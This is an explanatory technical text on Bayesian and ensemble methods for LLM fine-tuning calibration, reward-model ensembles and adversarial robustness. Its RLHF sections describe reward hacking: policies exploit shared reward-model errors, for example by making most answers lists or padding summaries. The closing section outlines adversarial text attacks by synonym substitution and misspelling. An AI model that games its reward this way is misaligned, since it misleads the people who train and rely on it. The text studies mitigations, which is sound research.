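Certifying one picture with ten networks and 100,000 noisy copies takes a million passes. Horváth and colleagues used up to 55 times fewer copies by fixing the radius in advance and stopping as soon as the answer was clear. They also skipped the remaining networks when the first few agreed. Even without these savings, the ensemble certified more pictures at most radii than a single network given the same total number of passes. With the simplest training, three 20-layer networks also had a larger average certified radius than one 110-layer network with about twice their combined parameters.

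## Does sampling over parameters help large language models?

Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than the image classifiers discussed so far. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Laplace approximation's table of curvatures would have 49 billion billion entries, and a deep ensemble would require training and storing several complete copies of the model. Researchers therefore usually leave the pretrained parameters fixed and sample only a small set of parameters added for a new task.

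Training these added parameters is a form of transfer learning called fine-tuning. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining uses so much text that the model's confidence matches its accuracy fairly well, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples often makes it overconfident.

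### Sampling an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The pretrained matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so the adapter contains 65,536 numbers. Yang and colleagues' adapters for LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, had about 6 million parameters in total.

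Even 6 million parameters would need a curvature table with 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximate it with two smaller tables for each adapter matrix, one for the matrix's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of these is still as large as $W_0$, so they compress it further. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate the curvature around the result, which gives a bell curve over the adapters' parameters.
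3. For each new question, compute how the score of every possible answer changes with those parameters. This converts the bell curve over parameters into one over scores.
4. Draw many sets of scores from that curve, turn each into probabilities, and average them.

Suppose a question has two answers, and the fine-tuned model scores one 4 higher than the other. Softmax turns this lead into a probability of 98%. If the lead instead follows a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 4, the averaged probability is about 82%. The same answer still scores higher because the curve is centred on the original lead, so with two answers this method can change the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

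### Results on small fine-tuning sets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions and compared Laplace-LoRA with a single adapter and with an ensemble of three adapters. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is always 90% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. The table gives results for three of the question sets after 5,000 training steps.

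| Task | Accuracy (%): one adapter | Ensemble | Laplace | Calibration error (points): one adapter | Ensemble | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 |

The ensemble was more accurate than the single adapter on all six tasks, by 0.6 to 1.9 points, but remained overconfident. Each Winogrande question has two possible answers, so giving each a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69. The single adapter's loss was 3.15 and the ensemble's was 2.46, both much higher than that baseline. Laplace-LoRA's loss was 0.60.

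Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, achieves most of this improvement. It divides all of a trained model's scores by one number, chosen on held-out examples to make the model's confidence more accurate. (This temperature is unrelated to that of a cold posterior.) When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for such tuning, the calibration error on Winogrande was 30.8 points for the single adapter, 12.8 with temperature scaling and 7.8 with Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks, but its loss was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower. However, Laplace-LoRA can use the marginal likelihood to set its prior instead of held-out examples, which helps when data are scarce.

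Neither the ensemble nor Laplace-LoRA made the model's confidence reliable on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the single adapter answered 37.4% of law questions correctly, with a calibration error of 35.2 points. The ensemble's error was 32.7 points and Laplace-LoRA's was 24.7, while accuracy was almost the same.

### Variational adapters and a common benchmark

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the adapter's distribution during fine-tuning instead of adding it afterwards. It applies Bayes by Backprop to $A$, giving each entry a mean and a standard deviation, and keeps a single value for each entry of $B$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. Random noise in both matrices would disturb the model before it had learned anything, and averaging out that noise would take an impractical number of samples. The entries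 of $A$ vary independently, but $B$ mixes them, so the model's full weights vary together.

Later methods reduce the number of random values or the amount of training. ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), places a short list of random numbers between $B$ and $A$. At rank 8, each adapter needs 8 standard deviations, while BLoB needs 32,768 for a matrix of the size above. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a trained adapter and searches for the most noise that can be added while keeping performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance.

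Several methods from 2026 introduce randomness in different ways. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the amount of noise depend on the input, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the adapter's ranks. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 84% lower calibration error on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the resources to train as an ordinary adapter. A reduction this large is easier to achieve when the baseline is a badly overconfident adapter, so temperature scaling is a more informative comparison.

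*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* makes that comparison for several methods, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free noise at every model size. According to the paper, the usual tests leave little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a comparison on such a task mostly measures how well each method corrects confidence.

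The amount of training data made more difference. With small training sets on Winogrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than a single adapter, but the methods' calibration converged as the sets grew. In an active learning test, the model had to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas, starting with ten labelled examples. Every Bayesian method except Laplace had a lower loss than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. However, the Bayesian methods chose examples by BALD and the single adapters by total entropy, so the lower loss could come from better predictions or from a better choice of examples.

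Deep ensembles of ten adapters also did well in that test, but across the whole benchmark BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free noise often beat them and took less time to train. All of these methods need ten passes through the model for each prediction, while temperature scaling needs one. Laplace-LoRA gave inconsistent results and needed far more memory than the others at prediction time, when it has to compute gradients for every new question. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1–5% more memory, but that figure was for fine-tuning and estimating the curvature.

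### Optimising against a reward model

Developers also use ensembles in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's probability that people prefer the first answer is $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

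RLHF resembles an attack on the reward model. An attacker searches for a picture that raises a classifier's loss, and RLHF searches for answers that raise a learned score. Both searches favour inputs on which the network's errors raise the quantity being maximised. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic". Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, which limits the search much as a perturbation budget limits an attack. If training goes too far, the learned score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

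A flawed score can lead a developer to choose bad answers even without further training of the language model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good answer. The chance of choosing a bad answer is then about 1% with ten candidates and 63% with a thousand.

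Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares the rules on three invented answers with $\lambda = 0.5$.

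| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bad, but fools one reward model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other two rules reject the bad answer that only one reward model scores too highly, but none of the three rejects the one that all five score too highly.

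Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five reward models, each with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on its preferences. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of these preferences to imitate human disagreement. The members of each ensemble had the same pretraining and differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of the training data.

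With reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 candidate answers, every rule for combining the models' scores improved the final quality by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, the gain was as much as 70–75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

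In RLHF training, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse. When labels were noisy, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold if training maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Maximising the mean had apparently moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

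### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and found more limited benefits. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles of five whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

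All these reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged more after RLHF optimised against one of them, especially if their pretraining differed. A test on Reddit post summaries used the largest reward models to select the best of many candidates. The table shows how often a still larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model.

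| Reward model | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3 |
| Five with different fine-tuning, mean score | 87.3 |
| Five with different pretraining, mean score | 90.0 |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A different language model, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles' answers above those chosen with single reward models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in RLHF.

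Even when the members of an ensemble had different pretraining, they rewarded the same superficial features. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after RLHF with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement did not discourage them, as with the answer in the table that fools all five models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, which is also its limit with image classifiers.

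The choice of judge may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues measured quality with a neural network. If that network shared a bias with the smaller networks, such as a preference for long answers, their experiments could not reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules for combining scores, and the mean was usually at or near the top. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people, whereas Coste and colleagues' clearest evidence against the mean came from preferences they had reversed at random.

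Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

For large $\beta$ the formula gives nearly the mean, and for small $\beta$ nearly the lowest score. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The answer with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 gets 2.17 when $\beta = 10$, still above the good answer's 2, but only 1.22 when $\beta = 1$. If all five scores are 3, the formula gives 3 for every $\beta$, so combining the scores more cautiously can't correct an error that every reward model makes to the same degree.

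Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), but much recent work aims to reduce the computing resources they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three final layers and found that it performed about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. But both designs share one pretrained network, which was the less effective arrangement in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

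*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to estimate a range for each score, on the grounds that ensembles take too much compute to run throughout RLHF. The method has a guarantee on how often the range contains the correct value. Such guarantees normally assume that new answers resemble those used to set the range, but RLHF changes the answers.

Two other results bear on the value of caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduced rewards when either the ensemble or the human judges disagreed, and reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. The agents moved around a simple grid, where shared errors may be much rarer than in language. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used an ensemble of three reward models to study language models trained in two stages. It reports that keeping a model close to its starting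 point in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second. This shows that a cautious rule at one stage need not make the whole process safer, though the study didn't test the disagreement penalty.

### Adversarial text

There is much less evidence on whether sampling protects language models from deliberately altered text. Attackers can't make tiny changes to words as they can to pixels, so they typically substitute synonyms or add misspellings that a person can still read. The *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* experiments added random noise to medical images but included no attack. Every method lost accuracy as the noise increased, but the Bayesian methods and temperature scaling were less confident in their mistakes than single adapters were.

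*Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) did test attacks, on a small language model, ALBERT. It sampled the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the others, instead of its parameters. It ran 1,000 attacks of each of three standard kinds, and more of them failed against the sampled version than against the ordinary one. The attacks were ready-made and black-box, not adaptive. The sampled model's inconsistent answers may have disrupted the attacks, as dropout's may have in Galinkin's tests on images. An adaptive attacker could compensate by repeating each query.

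*Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that ensembles of text classifiers resisted adversarial text. The defence relies on a finding that an attack's success depends strongly on how many values the classifier uses to represent each word, so text designed against one classifier often fails against another that uses more or fewer values. As with images, resistance to attacks designed against a different classifier doesn't show how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who knows all its members.
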